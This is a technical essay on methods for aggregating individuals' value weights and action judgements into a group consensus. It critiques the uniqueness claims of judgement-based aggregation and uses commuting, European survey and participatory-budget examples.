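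The choice affects the reasons the group can give for opposing car commuting. It could cite pollution and call congestion irrelevant, or cite congestion and call pollution irrelevant. The choice also affects later decisions. Suppose a bypass scores −1 on environmentalism, 1 on transport efficiency and 0 on freedom. Its overall score is −2/3 if the remaining weight goes to environmentalism and 2/3 if it goes to transport efficiency.

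In general, a shift of weight is a list of changes *d*, one for each value, that sum to zero. It leaves every score unchanged if

$$d \cdot g(a) = 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

In the commuting example, moving weight from environmentalism to efficiency is a shift of this kind. For any finite *p* above 1, the consensus weights are unique if every shift changes the score of at least one action. With *n* values, this requires at least *n* − 1 actions, though fewer can be enough if the judgements of not acting add information. Abia Alonso's survey test has four values but only two actions, and it sets the judgements of not acting to zero, so it doesn't meet this condition.

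Having enough actions doesn't guarantee that the condition holds. If two values produce the same judgement of every action, weight can move between them without changing any score, however many actions there are. The tram and the road meet the condition for three values, because no shift of weight leaves both of their scores unchanged.

(The weights can also be unique when the condition fails. If two of the three commuters cared only about freedom, the *p* = 1 consensus score would be 1, and the only way to reach it would be to give freedom all the weight.)

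The condition is not enough to determine the weights at *p* = ∞. In the transport example, the widest disagreement is about the road, where the neighbour's and the shopkeeper's scores are 0.87 apart. The consensus score for the road must therefore be halfway between them, at −0.145. The tram can then have any score from −0.085 to 0.365 without creating a larger gap, so the weight on the environment can be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.36, and the weight on thrift anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.50.

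### Where the uniqueness proof goes wrong

Abia Alonso argues that judgement-based aggregation has a unique solution whenever *p* is above 1. His proof relies on strict convexity. A function is strictly convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph lies above the graph, as it does for a bowl. Such a function can't have two lowest points, because a point between them would be lower still.

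For finite *p* above 1, the sum of the gaps raised to the power *p* is strictly convex in the consensus *scores*. It is not always strictly convex in the *weights*, although the proof assumes that this follows. Different weights can produce the same scores, and therefore the same sum, so more than one set of weights can minimise it.

The same argument does work for value-weight aggregation at finite *p* above 1, because the identity matrices in the regression used by Lera-Leri and colleagues lose no information. Judgement-based aggregation replaces those matrices with the table of value judgements, which may give two different sets of weights the same scores.

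The same problem occurs in regression, which predicts an outcome by multiplying variables by coefficients and adding the results. Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, explains that ordinary regression has many solutions when there are more variables than observations. At least one variable will then have a positive coefficient in one solution and a negative one in another, which generally makes the coefficients impossible to interpret.

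He also gives an example from the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero. When two algorithms solved the same problem, the fourth variable had a coefficient of 0.497 in one solution and 0 in the other. Value weights can't be negative, but a value can similarly look important or irrelevant depending on which solution the program returns.

Abia Alonso's conclusion still holds for the consensus *scores*, which are unique for finite *p* above 1 even when the weights aren't. *Tests in adaptive regression via the Kac-Rice formula* (2013) contains a short proof of the equivalent result for regression. Suppose two optimal sets of weights gave different scores. Averaging the weights would also average the scores, and by strict convexity the averaged scores would have a smaller total distance, so the original weights would not have been optimal.

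How much the ambiguity matters depends on how a group will use its value system. A group that only wants scores for a fixed list of actions can use any of the tied weights, but one that wants to publish its priorities or apply them to new decisions needs to know which weights are well determined. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define an agent's value system as a preference ordering, and they accept that several formulas can represent the same ordering. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) also measures the difference between value systems by the preferences they lead to, so two with different weights can count as equivalent.

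Tibshirani's remedy for the lasso is to calculate the range of each coefficient across all the solutions. A group could do the same for its weights. In the commuting example at *p* = 2, it would report exactly 1/3 for freedom and a range from 0 to 2/3 for each of the other values. This is less tidy than three equal weights, but it accurately describes what the agents' judgements of car commuting imply.

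### Two versions of the principle

Abia Alonso based the method on his value utility alignment principle. A consensus value system satisfies this principle if it minimises

$$\sum_k \sum_a d\big(u(a), u_k(a)\big)$$

where *d* is a measure of the distance between two scores. The principle doesn't specify which measure to use. Choosing the gap raised to the power *p* gives the judgement-based formula for any finite *p*. The formula for *p* = ∞ doesn't quite fit, because it minimises the largest gap and the principle minimises a sum.

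Minimal decision divergence, the later version, applies to decisions. In a participatory budget, the best consensus would fund a set of projects as close as possible to the sets that the citizens' own value systems would fund. Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between two value systems by how much their decisions differ, but leave developing such a method to future work. They allow the comparison to use pairs of actions, complete rankings or scores, so matching scores is only one way to apply the principle.

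The two versions can favour different results. At *p* = ∞, the commuting group gives car commuting a neutral score of 0, although one agent is strongly in favour and two are strongly opposed. This score makes the largest gap in scores as small as possible. But if the decision is whether to encourage or discourage car commuting, a neutral score matches none of the three agents, and any negative score matches two.

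The two formulas also treat *p* = ∞ differently when there are several actions. The thesis formula depends only on the largest gap between one agent and the consensus on one action. The general formula in the workshop paper minimises the largest overall distance between any agent and the consensus. If that distance adds up disagreements across actions, an agent who disagrees slightly with the consensus about everything could determine the result. Under the thesis formula, that agent would have no influence as long as another agent had a larger disagreement on a single action.

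### A principle that restates the formula

Abia Alonso says that judgement-based aggregation satisfies the value utility alignment principle "by construction". This is true for finite *p* with the matching distance, but only because the principle and the formula are the same thing. Value-weight aggregation would also satisfy a "value weight alignment principle" of keeping the consensus weights as close as possible to the agents' weights. Satisfying such a principle is therefore no evidence that one method is better than another.

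The argument for judgement-based aggregation depends on the reason for adopting the principle. Abia Alonso argues that a group mostly uses values to make decisions, so a consensus should reflect the decisions the group's members would make. This is plausible for a city with a list of projects, but weaker for a charity that doesn't yet know what it will fund. An independent requirement, such as unanimity over actions, would be a more informative test.

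He also claims that judgement-based aggregation is the only method based on the principle, because its solution is unique. The solution often isn't unique, as the commuting example shows. Even if it were, the principle doesn't specify the distance, and each choice of distance gives a different method. Value-weight aggregation can also satisfy the principle. When the distance is the squared gap, the agents' mean weights are always among the best solutions, and a group can calculate them without considering any actions.

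Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues say that their limits on how far a group may move from each member's weights and value judgements also implement minimal decision divergence. The members of each group find the closest agreement within these limits. To measure closeness in weights, they divide each gap by 1 minus the agent's own weight for that value and square the result. The same change in weight therefore counts as larger when the value is more important to the agent. For the resident, moving the environment's weight by 0.1 gives (0.1/0.5)² = 0.04, while moving mobility's weight by 0.1 gives (0.1/0.75)², or about 0.018.

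This formula doesn't include the overall scores of actions. The limits cap how far the group's scores can be from each member's, but the method doesn't minimise those differences. It therefore implements minimal decision divergence only loosely, though it does protect members' priorities, which judgement-based aggregation doesn't.

### How far the priorities can stray

Suppose the tram is the only project and ten residents all have weights of 0.50 for the environment, 0.25 for thrift and 0.25 for mobility, which give the tram a score of 0.35. The neighbour's weights of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 also give it 0.35, so judgement-based aggregation counts those weights as a perfect consensus, with a distance of zero. The group could end up with a value system that puts nearly all its weight on mobility and none on thrift, even though all ten residents agree on a different set of weights.

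Abia and colleagues intend minimal decision divergence to preserve "the underlying value-based reasoning" as well as the decisions. The formula ensures only that some set of weights produces the scores, and those weights may not resemble anyone's. The city could truthfully explain how the consensus value system produces 0.35 for the tram and still give reasons that all ten residents would reject.

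A simple improvement would be to break ties with value-weight aggregation. Among the weights with the best scores, the group would choose those closest to its members' own. The ten residents would then get their own weights back. In the commuting example, using squared distances for this step would produce exactly the weights that Abia Alonso reports.

This only helps with ties. If another set of weights brings the scores even slightly closer to the agents' scores, the method will choose it, however unfamiliar its priorities are. A group that cares about both scores and weights could minimise a combination of the two distances, but it would have to decide how much each should count.

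## When the two methods agree and how far they differ

If all agents share the same value judgements, the two methods always share a solution when *p* = 2, when there are only two values, or when there are only two agents. Abia Alonso proved all three results by setting the derivatives of the distances to zero and relying on each solution being unique. Since judgement-based solutions often aren't unique, the proofs below use a different argument. They show that the methods share a solution, which is slightly weaker than showing that they always return the same one.

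### Squared distances

Take any *N* numbers *x₁, …, x_N* with mean *m*, and a candidate *c* to stand for them. The squared gaps split into two parts:

$$\sum_k (x_k - c)^2 = \sum_k (x_k - m)^2 + N(m - c)^2$$

This follows from writing each gap as (*x_k* − *m*) + (*m* − *c*), squaring it and adding up the results. The cross terms add up to zero because the gaps above the mean cancel those below it. The squares of (*x_k* − *m*) measure the spread of the numbers around their mean, which does not depend on *c*. The square of (*m* − *c*) is zero when *c* is the mean and positive otherwise.

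For value-weight aggregation, the numbers are the agents' weights for one value. The mean is best for each value, and the means sum to 1, so the mean weights are the consensus. For judgement-based aggregation, the numbers are the agents' scores for one action. If $\bar w$ is the list of mean weights, then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_k w_k \cdot g(a) = \bar w \cdot g(a)$$

The mean weights therefore give every action its mean score, and the second part of the distance is zero for all actions at once. (This step needs shared judgements, because *g(a)* has to be the same for everyone.)

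In the transport example, the spread of the three people's scores is 0.1176 for the tram and 0.4218 for the road. The total, 0.5394, is the minimum, and the mean weights reach it. Equal weights would score the tram at 0.20 instead of 0.21 and the road at −0.30 instead of −0.23, which adds 3 × (0.01² + 0.07²) = 0.015 to the total.

This is why the mean weights satisfy the value utility alignment principle for squared gaps, whatever projects a group later has to consider.

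The result still holds when some agents have more influence than others, as long as the weighted mean of Lera-Leri and colleagues replaces the ordinary one and each agent's influence is the same for every value. The formula of Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues doesn't meet this second condition, because it gives people more influence over the values they care about most. The resident and his neighbour have mean weights of 0.30, 0.125 and 0.575 for the environment, thrift and mobility. For a group of these two, the formula would give about 0.13, 0 and 0.87. It multiplies the neighbour's squared gap on mobility by 100 and the resident's by less than 2, so the agreement is close to her weights. This change in weights raises the road's score from −0.055 to 0.26.

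### Total utility and the word "utilitarian"

Under the mean weights, an action's score is the average of everyone's scores, so actions are ranked by their total score. For the three people in the transport example, the totals are 0.63 for the tram and −0.69 for the road.

If these scores are people's utilities, as Abia Alonso calls them, this is the classic utilitarian rule of choosing the option with the highest total utility. In the literature on value systems, however, "utilitarian" usually refers to *p* = 1, which leads towards medians.

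The usage goes back to work on group decisions. González-Pachón and Romero (2016), in *Bentham, Marx and Rawls ethical principles*, derived three ethical principles as special cases of minimising a distance with exponent *p*. Salas-Molina and colleagues explain the case of Bentham's utilitarianism by treating a person's welfare as minus the distance between that person's judgements and the consensus. Maximising total welfare then means minimising total distance, which corresponds to *p* = 1.

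They illustrate the principle with a choice between a parking lot and a bike lane, and conclude that the parking lot yields the greatest welfare because most people drive. But they also describe the principle as giving a unit of welfare the same social value whoever receives it, so the answer should depend on how much each person gains or loses. Suppose 60 drivers score the parking lot at 0.1 and 40 cyclists score it at −0.5. The consensus score at *p* = 1 is the median, 0.1, so the group favours the parking lot. The total score is 6 − 20 = −14, so the consensus at *p* = 2, which is the mean, is −0.14 and the group opposes it.

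Abia Alonso and colleagues recommend "utilitarian" aggregation, with *p* = 1, for a participatory budget with high and representative turnout, and they correctly say that it produces a median value system. A city that took "utilitarian" in its ordinary sense, and wanted the projects with the highest total score, would need *p* = 2.

Other papers add to the confusion by using the labels differently. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues keep "utilitarian" for *p* = 1 but say that their own method, which maximises a sum of utilities that again measure closeness, could be considered egalitarian. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls its whole framework "welfarist utilitarian" because each agent adds up different sources of good. Each agent does this across its own values, before anyone combines the agents.

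The case for calling *p* = 2 utilitarian also has weak points. An action judgement measures how far an action promotes the values a person cares about, and they may score a project highly even if it will never benefit them. Adding up scores also assumes that 0.1 means the same for everyone. The model builds in this assumption by making each person's weights sum to 1, so someone with strong feelings about every public question has no more weight to distribute than someone who barely cares. It is safer to say that the mean weights rank actions by total score.

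### Two values

With two values, an agent's second weight is always 1 minus the first, so a single number describes how far an agent is from the consensus. The gap between their scores for an action is

$$u_k(a) - u(a) = \big(g_1(a) - g_2(a)\big)\,(w_{k1} - w_1)$$

Raising these gaps to the power *p* and adding them up gives

$$\sum_k \sum_a |u_k(a) - u(a)|^p = \left(\sum_a |g_1(a) - g_2(a)|^p\right) \sum_k |w_{k1} - w_1|^p$$

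The factor in large brackets depends on the actions but not on the consensus. The remaining sum is half the distance used in value-weight aggregation, because an agent's gap is the same size on both values. The two distances are therefore proportional, so the same weights minimise both. This also holds at *p* = 1, where the methods have the same ties. When *p* is infinite, the largest gap replaces each sum and the argument still holds.

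In a version of the transport example with only two values, the environment and thrift, their judgements differ by 1.3 for the tram and 0.1 for the road. Moving 0.1 of weight from one value to the other therefore changes the tram's score by 0.13 and the road's by 0.01. Adding a library to the list of actions would change the size of the distance, but not which weights make it smallest. The exception is a list where the two values' judgements are identical for every action. The bracketed factor is then zero, so judgement-based aggregation allows any weights.

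Lera-Leri and colleagues' European data covered only religiosity and permissiveness, so the data could not have shown a difference between the methods if the agents shared the same judgements of actions. For this reason, Abia Alonso added two more values when he used the same survey.

### Two agents

For two agents, the midpoint of their weights is an optimal consensus under both methods for every *p*. If two numbers are a distance *D* apart, their gaps from any candidate add up to at least *D*. The midpoint reaches that minimum with two equal gaps, and for a given total, equal gaps have the smallest sum of powers and the smallest maximum. This applies to both methods because the midpoint of the agents' weights is halfway between them on every value and gives every action a score halfway between theirs.

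At the midpoint between the resident and his neighbour, the tram scores 0.35, the same score each of them gives it, and the road scores −0.055, halfway between their scores of −0.40 and 0.29.

For two agents, the two methods can return different weights when *p* = 1, although Abia Alonso concludes that their weights are always identical. He shows that the two gaps, each raised to the power *p* − 1, are equal, and infers that the gaps themselves are equal. But at *p* = 1 that power is zero, so both sides equal 1 whatever the gaps are. The resident's weights, the neighbour's weights and any mixture of the two are then valid solutions under both methods, so one method could return the resident's weights and the other the neighbour's.

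Infinite *p* also allows more than one answer. The pair disagree most about mobility, so value-weight aggregation fixes its weight at 0.575. Thrift can then have any weight from 0 to 0.25, and the remaining weight goes to the environment.

### Random value systems

Outside these three cases, the methods can give different answers, and Abia Alonso used random numbers to find out how often they do. He counts a difference in a value's weight as significant if it is more than a fifth of the weight each value would have under an equal split. With five values, for example, the threshold is 0.04.

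His first example has four agents, five values and five actions. At *p* = 1, the second value has a weight of 0.199 under value-weight aggregation and 0.055 under judgement-based aggregation. The third value's weights are 0.148 and 0.265, respectively. The other three values' weights each differ by no more than 0.04 between the methods. At *p* = 2, the two methods give the same weight to each value. At *p* = ∞, none of the differences is significant, but the fourth value's weight is 0.190 under one method and 0.225 under the other, which moves it from third place to second.

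He also plotted the weights for 300 finite values of *p* up to 1,000. They jump suddenly between 400 and 500, but only because gaps smaller than 1, raised to such high powers, become so tiny that the program stores them as zero. He advises ignoring the results above 400 and calculating *p* = ∞ separately.

A larger experiment covered groups of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 agents, with the same choices for the number of values. Each combination had ten set-ups, with one to ten actions. The methods always agreed when there were two values or two agents. The table adds up the results for the other group sizes, so each row covers 40 set-ups.

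| Values | Same order, *p* = 1 | Same order, *p* = 2 | Same order, *p* = ∞ | Significant differences per set-up, *p* = 1 | Significant differences per set-up, *p* = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 18 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 6 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 1.43 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4.25 | 1.58 |

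The methods differ more at *p* = 1 than at *p* = ∞, and more as the number of values grows. The growth with the number of values is partly due to measuring difference by the order of the values. Three values have 6 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so with ten values a trivial change in the weights can easily swap two adjacent values. But at *p* = 1 the share of values with significantly different weights also rises, from about 6% with three values to about 43% with ten.

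Abia Alonso also concludes that the methods diverge as the number of agents grows, but his figures support this less well. At *p* = 1, the number of set-ups in which the two orders matched rose from 12 of 40 with three agents to 15 of 40 with ten. At *p* = ∞, it fell from 21 to 15. Each combination was tested on only ten random set-ups, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

The experiment's random numbers also don't resemble most real groups. It drew each agent's weights independently and rescaled them to sum to 1, so there are no clusters of like-minded people. It also drew the judgements at random, although real values often favour the same actions. The experiment shows that the methods often disagree, but not how often they would disagree for a particular city's residents.

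### Thirty-six countries

Abia Alonso then applied both methods to the 2017 European Values Study, with 36 countries as the agents. About 50,000 respondents remained after he removed those with missing answers. He used four values: religiousness, permissiveness, liberalism and conservatism. A country's weights for religiousness and permissiveness again come from the shares of its people who do and don't consider religion important. Its weights for liberalism and conservatism come from the shares who place themselves on the political left and right. He halved the shares so that the four weights sum to 1.

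The two actions are divorce and parenting by same-sex couples. He averaged the opinions of religious, permissive, liberal and conservative respondents across Europe to get one shared set of judgements:

| | Religiousness | Permissiveness | Liberalism | Conservatism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | −0.01 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Same-sex parenting | −0.29 | 0.20 | 0.11 | −0.17 |

He presents the test as a proof of concept, since the survey doesn't measure value weights as his model defines them.

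The next table shows the consensus weights he reports. The last two columns, which aren't in the thesis, show the action judgements that follow from those weights.

| *p* | Method | Religiousness | Permissiveness | Liberalism | Conservatism | Divorce | Same-sex parenting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Value-weight | 0.260 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.260 | 0.250 | −0.045 |
| 1 | Judgement-based | 0.280 | 0.230 | 0.227 | 0.263 | 0.241 | −0.055 |
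| 2 | Both | 0.260 | 0.239 | 0.237 | 0.263 | 0.249 | −0.046 |
| ∞ | Value-weight | 0.285 | 0.215 | 0.237 | 0.263 | 0.237 | −0.058 |
| ∞ | Judgement-based | 0.257 | 0.090 | 0.341 | 0.312 | 0.219 | −0.072 |

At *p* = 1, the two methods give such similar weights that he considers the one change in their order, between permissiveness and liberalism, unimportant. At *p* = ∞, he finds "very significant changes". Permissiveness has a weight of 0.215 under one method and 0.090 under the other, and liberalism moves from third place to first.

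At *p* = ∞, the two methods' action judgements differ by only 0.017 on divorce and 0.014 on same-sex parenting, on a scale from −1 to 1. Both methods give divorce a mildly positive score and same-sex parenting a slightly negative one. The largest difference between the methods' weights is more than six times as big at *p* = ∞ as at *p* = 1, but the largest difference between their action scores is less than twice as big.

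These differences are also small compared with the disagreement between countries. Among the 11 countries whose weights he lists, scores for divorce run from about 0.12 in Georgia to 0.33 in Denmark, and each *p* = ∞ consensus is about 0.1 from both. A country that objects to one consensus would have little reason to prefer the other, at least on these two questions. The choice of method probably matters less here than whether to have a single consensus at all. When Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied moderate limits to the same survey, the 36 countries split into two groups, one mainly Eastern European, with Italy and Portugal, and the other mainly Western European.

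### Different weights with the same verdicts

The weights can differ so much because there are four values but only two actions. Even with the weights summing to 1, there is one way to shift them without changing either action's score. For every 0.10 added to liberalism, the group adds about 0.104 to conservatism and takes about 0.097 from religiousness and 0.107 from permissiveness. The scores for divorce and same-sex parenting then stay the same.

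Starting from the mean weights, this gives a line of equally good answers at *p* = 2. The table shows four points on the line, including both ends.

| Religiousness | Permissiveness | Liberalism | Conservatism | Divorce | Same-sex parenting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.490 | 0.493 | 0.000 | 0.016 | 0.249 | −0.046 |
| 0.260 | 0.239 | 0.237 | 0.263 | 0.249 | −0.046 |
| 0.167 | 0.136 | 0.333 | 0.363 | 0.249 | −0.046 |
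| 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.460 | 0.496 | 0.249 | −0.046 |

The second row is the answer given in the thesis. Religion has nearly all the weight in the first row, and politics has nearly all of it in the last. Judgement-based aggregation gives no basis for choosing among the rows.

The weights at *p* = ∞ can also move along a line without changing the two scores. Every country gives religiousness and permissiveness a combined weight of 0.5, because of the way Abia Alonso halved the shares, but his judgement-based consensus gives them only 0.347. Moving along the line until their combined weight is 0.5 gives weights of about 0.330, 0.170, 0.266 and 0.234. Because the two scores stay the same, these weights are exactly as good by the method's own standard.

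They are also much closer to the value-weight answer. The difference on permissiveness falls from 0.125 to 0.045, and none of the four differences exceeds 0.05, the threshold for significance with four values. The "very significant changes" disappear even though only the choice among tied answers is different.

Every country gives each pair of values half the weight, but the method does not require the consensus to do the same. This leaves the weights at *p* = 2 ambiguous. With that requirement, the two actions would be enough to determine them.

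### How the program chose

When answers tie, the one that appears in a table can depend on where the program's search began. Abia Alonso used the BFGS algorithm, which stays at its starting point if that point is already optimal.

His results suggest that the search often began at or near the mean weights. In the experiment with random numbers, the methods agreed in every set-up at *p* = 2, including those with ten values and a single action. In such a set-up, infinitely many sets of weights tie for best, and the proof guarantees only that the mean is one of them. A search from an arbitrary starting point would usually have ended at a different one. In the survey test at *p* = 2, the program also returned the mean out of a whole line of tied answers.

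The value-weight answer at *p* = ∞ supports the same conclusion. The widest disagreement is about religion, and it fixes the weights of religiousness at 0.285 and permissiveness at 0.215. Liberalism and conservatism share the other half, and the split between them can vary somewhat. The program gave each of these two a weight within 0.001 of its mean.

The perfect agreement at *p* = 2 is therefore partly a product of the search, and some of the disagreement at other values of *p* may be too. When the mean isn't optimal, the program has to move away from it, and its path determines which of the tied answers it reaches. This could affect a good part of the random experiment, which uses ten values. Determining ten weights generally takes nine independent scores. If he drew separate judgements for not acting, as in his first example, each action supplies two scores, so the set-ups with one to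 four actions have too few. These are four of the ten set-ups for each group size, and his averages combine them with the other six.

Ties don't explain every difference between the methods. At *p* = ∞ in the commuting example, individual freedom gets a third of the weight under value-weight aggregation and half under judgement-based aggregation, however the program breaks ties. To separate such differences from those that depend on which tied answer the program returns, a comparison could first measure how far apart the two methods' scores are. It could then find the closest pair of weights, one from each method, among all the tied answers and count only the gap between them as a difference between the methods.

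## How the list of actions shapes the result

Judgement-based aggregation fits its weights to a list of actions, so the result depends on which actions are listed. In the earlier commuting example, the only action was travelling by private car, which scores 1 under freedom and −1 under both environmentalism and transport efficiency. Suppose the city also considers a car-free centre, which scores 1 under environmentalism and −1 under the other two values, and a toll motorway, which scores 1 under efficiency and −1 under the other two. Each of the three agents still puts all its weight on one value.

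Every action now has one agent who scores it 1 and two who score it −1. If $w_i$ is the consensus weight of the value that favours action *i*, the consensus score is $u_i = 2w_i - 1$. At *p* = 1, the total distance for that action is

$$(1-u_i) + 2(1+u_i) = 3 + u_i = 2 + 2w_i$$

Each action therefore adds more to the total as the value that favours it gets more weight. With car commuting alone, the total is 2 + 2*w₁*, so minimising it gives freedom no weight. Adding the car-free centre makes the total 4 + 2*w₁* + 2*w₂*, which equals 6 − 2*w₃*, so efficiency gets all the weight. With all three actions, the total is 8 whatever the weights are. Listing car commuting a second time makes the total 10 + 2*w₁*, and freedom again gets no weight.

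The table lists the consensus weights of freedom, environmentalism and efficiency, in that order. Where it lists only the weight of freedom, the remaining weight can be divided between the other two values in any way.

| Actions on the list | *p* = 1 | *p* = 2 | *p* = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car commuting | Freedom 0 | Freedom 1/3 | Freedom 1/2 |
| Car commuting, car-free centre | 0, 0, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
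| All three | Any weights | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| All three, car commuting twice | Freedom 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

At *p* = 2 the mean weights are optimal for every list, as they always are when agents share their value judgements. At *p* = ∞ repeating an action doesn't affect the weights, because the largest gap stays the same, but omitting one can change them a lot. At other values of *p*, both repeating and omitting an action can change the weights. At *p* = 3, for example, listing car commuting twice raises the weight of freedom from 0.33 to 0.37.

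Value-weight aggregation doesn't use the list, so its answer is the same in every row.

Whoever writes the list therefore has some control over a judgement-based consensus. If residents submit the proposals and the city uses *p* = 1, someone who wants freedom to count for less can submit a second, slightly reworded proposal about car commuting.

### Actions left off the list

Suppose the city fits its consensus to car commuting and the car-free centre, and somebody later proposes the toll motorway. At *p* = 1, the consensus puts all its weight on efficiency, so it scores the motorway at 1. Two of the three agents score it at −1, and the mean of the three agents' scores is −1/3. At *p* = ∞, the consensus fitted to the same two actions puts no weight on efficiency and scores the motorway at −1.

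The *p* = 1 consensus looks better than equal weights if the city checks only the two actions on its list. Its total distance from the agents on those actions is 4, compared with 5.33 for equal weights. On the motorway, which was not on the list, its distance is 4, compared with 2.67 for equal weights. Over all three actions, both distances total 8, so the larger distance on the motorway cancels the advantage on the listed actions.

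A short list can also leave the score of a new action largely undetermined. If the resident, the neighbour and the shopkeeper from the transport example considered only the tram, the *p* = 1 consensus would score it at the median, 0.35. Many sets of weights give the tram that score, but their scores for the wider road range from −0.67 to 0.29.

Closeness in weights gives more protection, because value judgements can't go beyond −1 and 1. For any action *a*, listed or not,

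$$|u_k(a) - u(a)| \le \sum_i |w_{ki} - w_i|$$

The gaps between the resident's weights and the group's mean weights add up to 0.40, so his score for an action can't differ from the consensus score by more than 0.40. The differences for the tram and the road are 0.14 and 0.17. An action reaches the limit if it scores 1 under every value that he weights more heavily than the group does, and −1 under the rest. Value-weight aggregation at *p* = 1 minimises the sum of all the agents' limits, and so minimises their total worst-case disagreement with the consensus over any possible action that involves no new values.

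However, value-weight aggregation can depend on the list of *values*. Suppose three residents give the environment 0.6 and thrift 0.4, while two others care only about thrift. The *p* = 1 consensus is 0.6 for the environment and 0.4 for thrift. If the city divides the environment into air quality, wildlife and climate, and each of the three residents puts the 0.6 on a different one, the *p* = 1 consensus puts all its weight on thrift. The mean gives environmental values a total of 0.36 either way. Abia Alonso leaves the effect of overlapping values to future work.

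### Duplicates and near-duplicates

Voting theorists have long studied a similar problem, in which a party gains or loses by running several similar candidates, known as clones. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) calls two candidates perfect clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. None of the 1,070 Scottish local elections he examined had perfect clones, but near-clones from the same party were common. On average, voters ranked the closest pair in an election next to each other on about three quarters of the complete ballots.

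Some voting rules are unaffected by adding or removing a perfect clone of a candidate. Delemazure proves that under three of the best known of these rules, with at least four candidates, removing one of a pair of near-perfect clones can change the result, even if only one or a few voters in a very large electorate separate the pair. In real data, though, removing one of a pair was less likely to change the winner the closer the pair was to being perfect clones.

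The problem also affects chatbot training. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a program learns from these comparisons to give each answer a score, called a reward. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that adding a near-copy of one answer can substantially change the rewards, even if the new comparisons perfectly reflect people's preferences. They also tested this on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to simulate people who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions focusing on romance had the highest average reward at first, but those focusing on art did after the researchers added near-copies. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that rewards can depend on how densely a sample covers each kind of answer.

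As a remedy, Procaccia and his co-authors weight each answer by how much of the space of possible answers is closer to it than to any other answer. In the Paris test, this kept the rewards roughly stable. But a near-copy can take almost all the weight of the original. In their geometric example, an item has a weight of 0.375 until a near-copy appears, after which the original has 0.025 and the copy 0.395. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, object to this and propose a method that gives near-copies similar weights. They draw a ball of fixed radius around each item. Every point inside the balls counts equally and is split equally among the items whose balls contain it. An item's weight is its share of the total.

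A simpler method, from *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026), divides an option's weight by the number of options that closely resemble it, including itself. If the city did this with its actions, the two copies of car commuting would each count as half an action. The *p* = 1 result would then be the same as if car commuting were listed only once.

Such methods need a measure of similarity between actions. Value systems already provide one, since two actions are similar if they have similar judgements under every value. The group still has to choose a radius or a threshold. Berriaud and Wattenhofer estimate their weights by random sampling, because the weights are probably impossible to compute exactly for long lists.

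The harder problem is deciding whether a duplicate is a mistake. Five welfare projects in five neighbourhoods may have identical value judgements, but the city still has to make five decisions. If it wants the least total disagreement over those decisions, it should count all five projects. But if one large project has been split into five parts, the city should count it once. The value judgements are the same in both cases, so somebody has to look at the projects themselves to tell which case applies.

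Reweighting also can't make up for a missing action. Whatever weights the city gives car commuting and the car-free centre, as long as both are above zero, the *p* = 1 consensus still puts all the value weight on efficiency and fully supports the motorway.

### Sampling, weighting and testing

A group with a very long list of actions could save computing time by fitting its consensus to a sample, but a sample tends to reproduce any imbalance in the list. At *p* = 1, chance can also decide the weights. If the city drew 100 actions from a pool with equal numbers of the three kinds, it might get 34 like car commuting and 33 of each of the others, which would give freedom no weight. This does no harm by the method's own standard, because all weights are equally good for the full pool, but another sample could easily give the city different priorities.

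The city could instead multiply each action's distance by the action's importance, or by the probability that the decision will come up. With accurate probabilities, the formula would measure expected disagreement over future decisions, a sensible thing to minimise. But somebody has to estimate the probabilities, and small errors can change the result. In the three-action example at *p* = 1, the value whose action has the lowest probability gets all the weight, even if the probabilities are 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32.

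A group can also use cross-validation, fitting the consensus to some of its actions and testing it on the rest. If the city left out each of the three actions in turn at *p* = 1, the distance on the omitted action would be 4 every time, compared with 2.67 for equal weights. This would be a strong reason not to use the fitted weights for new decisions. But the test needs enough actions that some can be left out, and it can't detect problems with kinds of action that aren't on the list at all.

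### Which method suits which use

Abia Alonso advises combining agents' value weights when future actions are unknown, and combining their judgements of actions when the list of actions is closed. His examples of unknown future actions include those of charities and of AI systems that must act in unpredictable settings.

In the later workshop paper, Abia Alonso and colleagues distinguish general methods, which work for any kind of decision, from methods tailored to one kind. They expect tailored methods, such as one that minimises differences in decisions, to give better results but to need more research, data and computing. They recommend tailored methods for important policy decisions, but suggest that a small municipality could use a general method for its participatory budget. Their advice on participatory budgeting therefore depends on the city's resources.

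Combining weights limits disagreement over unlisted actions, which supports using this method when the future is uncertain. The case for combining judgements is weaker for a short list than for a long, varied one, because a short list often leaves the weights undetermined. A group with a short list can still use the resulting scores for those actions, but it shouldn't treat the weights as its priorities or reuse them the following year. When *p* = 2 and the agents share value judgements, the group doesn't have to choose between the methods.

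### Participatory budgets in Barcelona and Warsaw

Participatory budgeting looks like a good case for combining judgements, because the list of proposals is usually final before people vote. In *Value Alignment in Participatory Budgeting*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2023) studied Barcelona's budget for 2020–2023 and Warsaw's for 2021. They looked for sets of proposals that had many votes and suited the city's values.

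The value weights came from public spending, on the assumption that a government spends most on what it values most. In Barcelona, social welfare had a weight of 0.195, equality 0.190 and healthcare 0.012. Healthcare's weight is probably so low because the Catalan government, not the city, pays for most of it. A proposal scored 1 under a value if it belonged to the matching area of spending and 0 otherwise.

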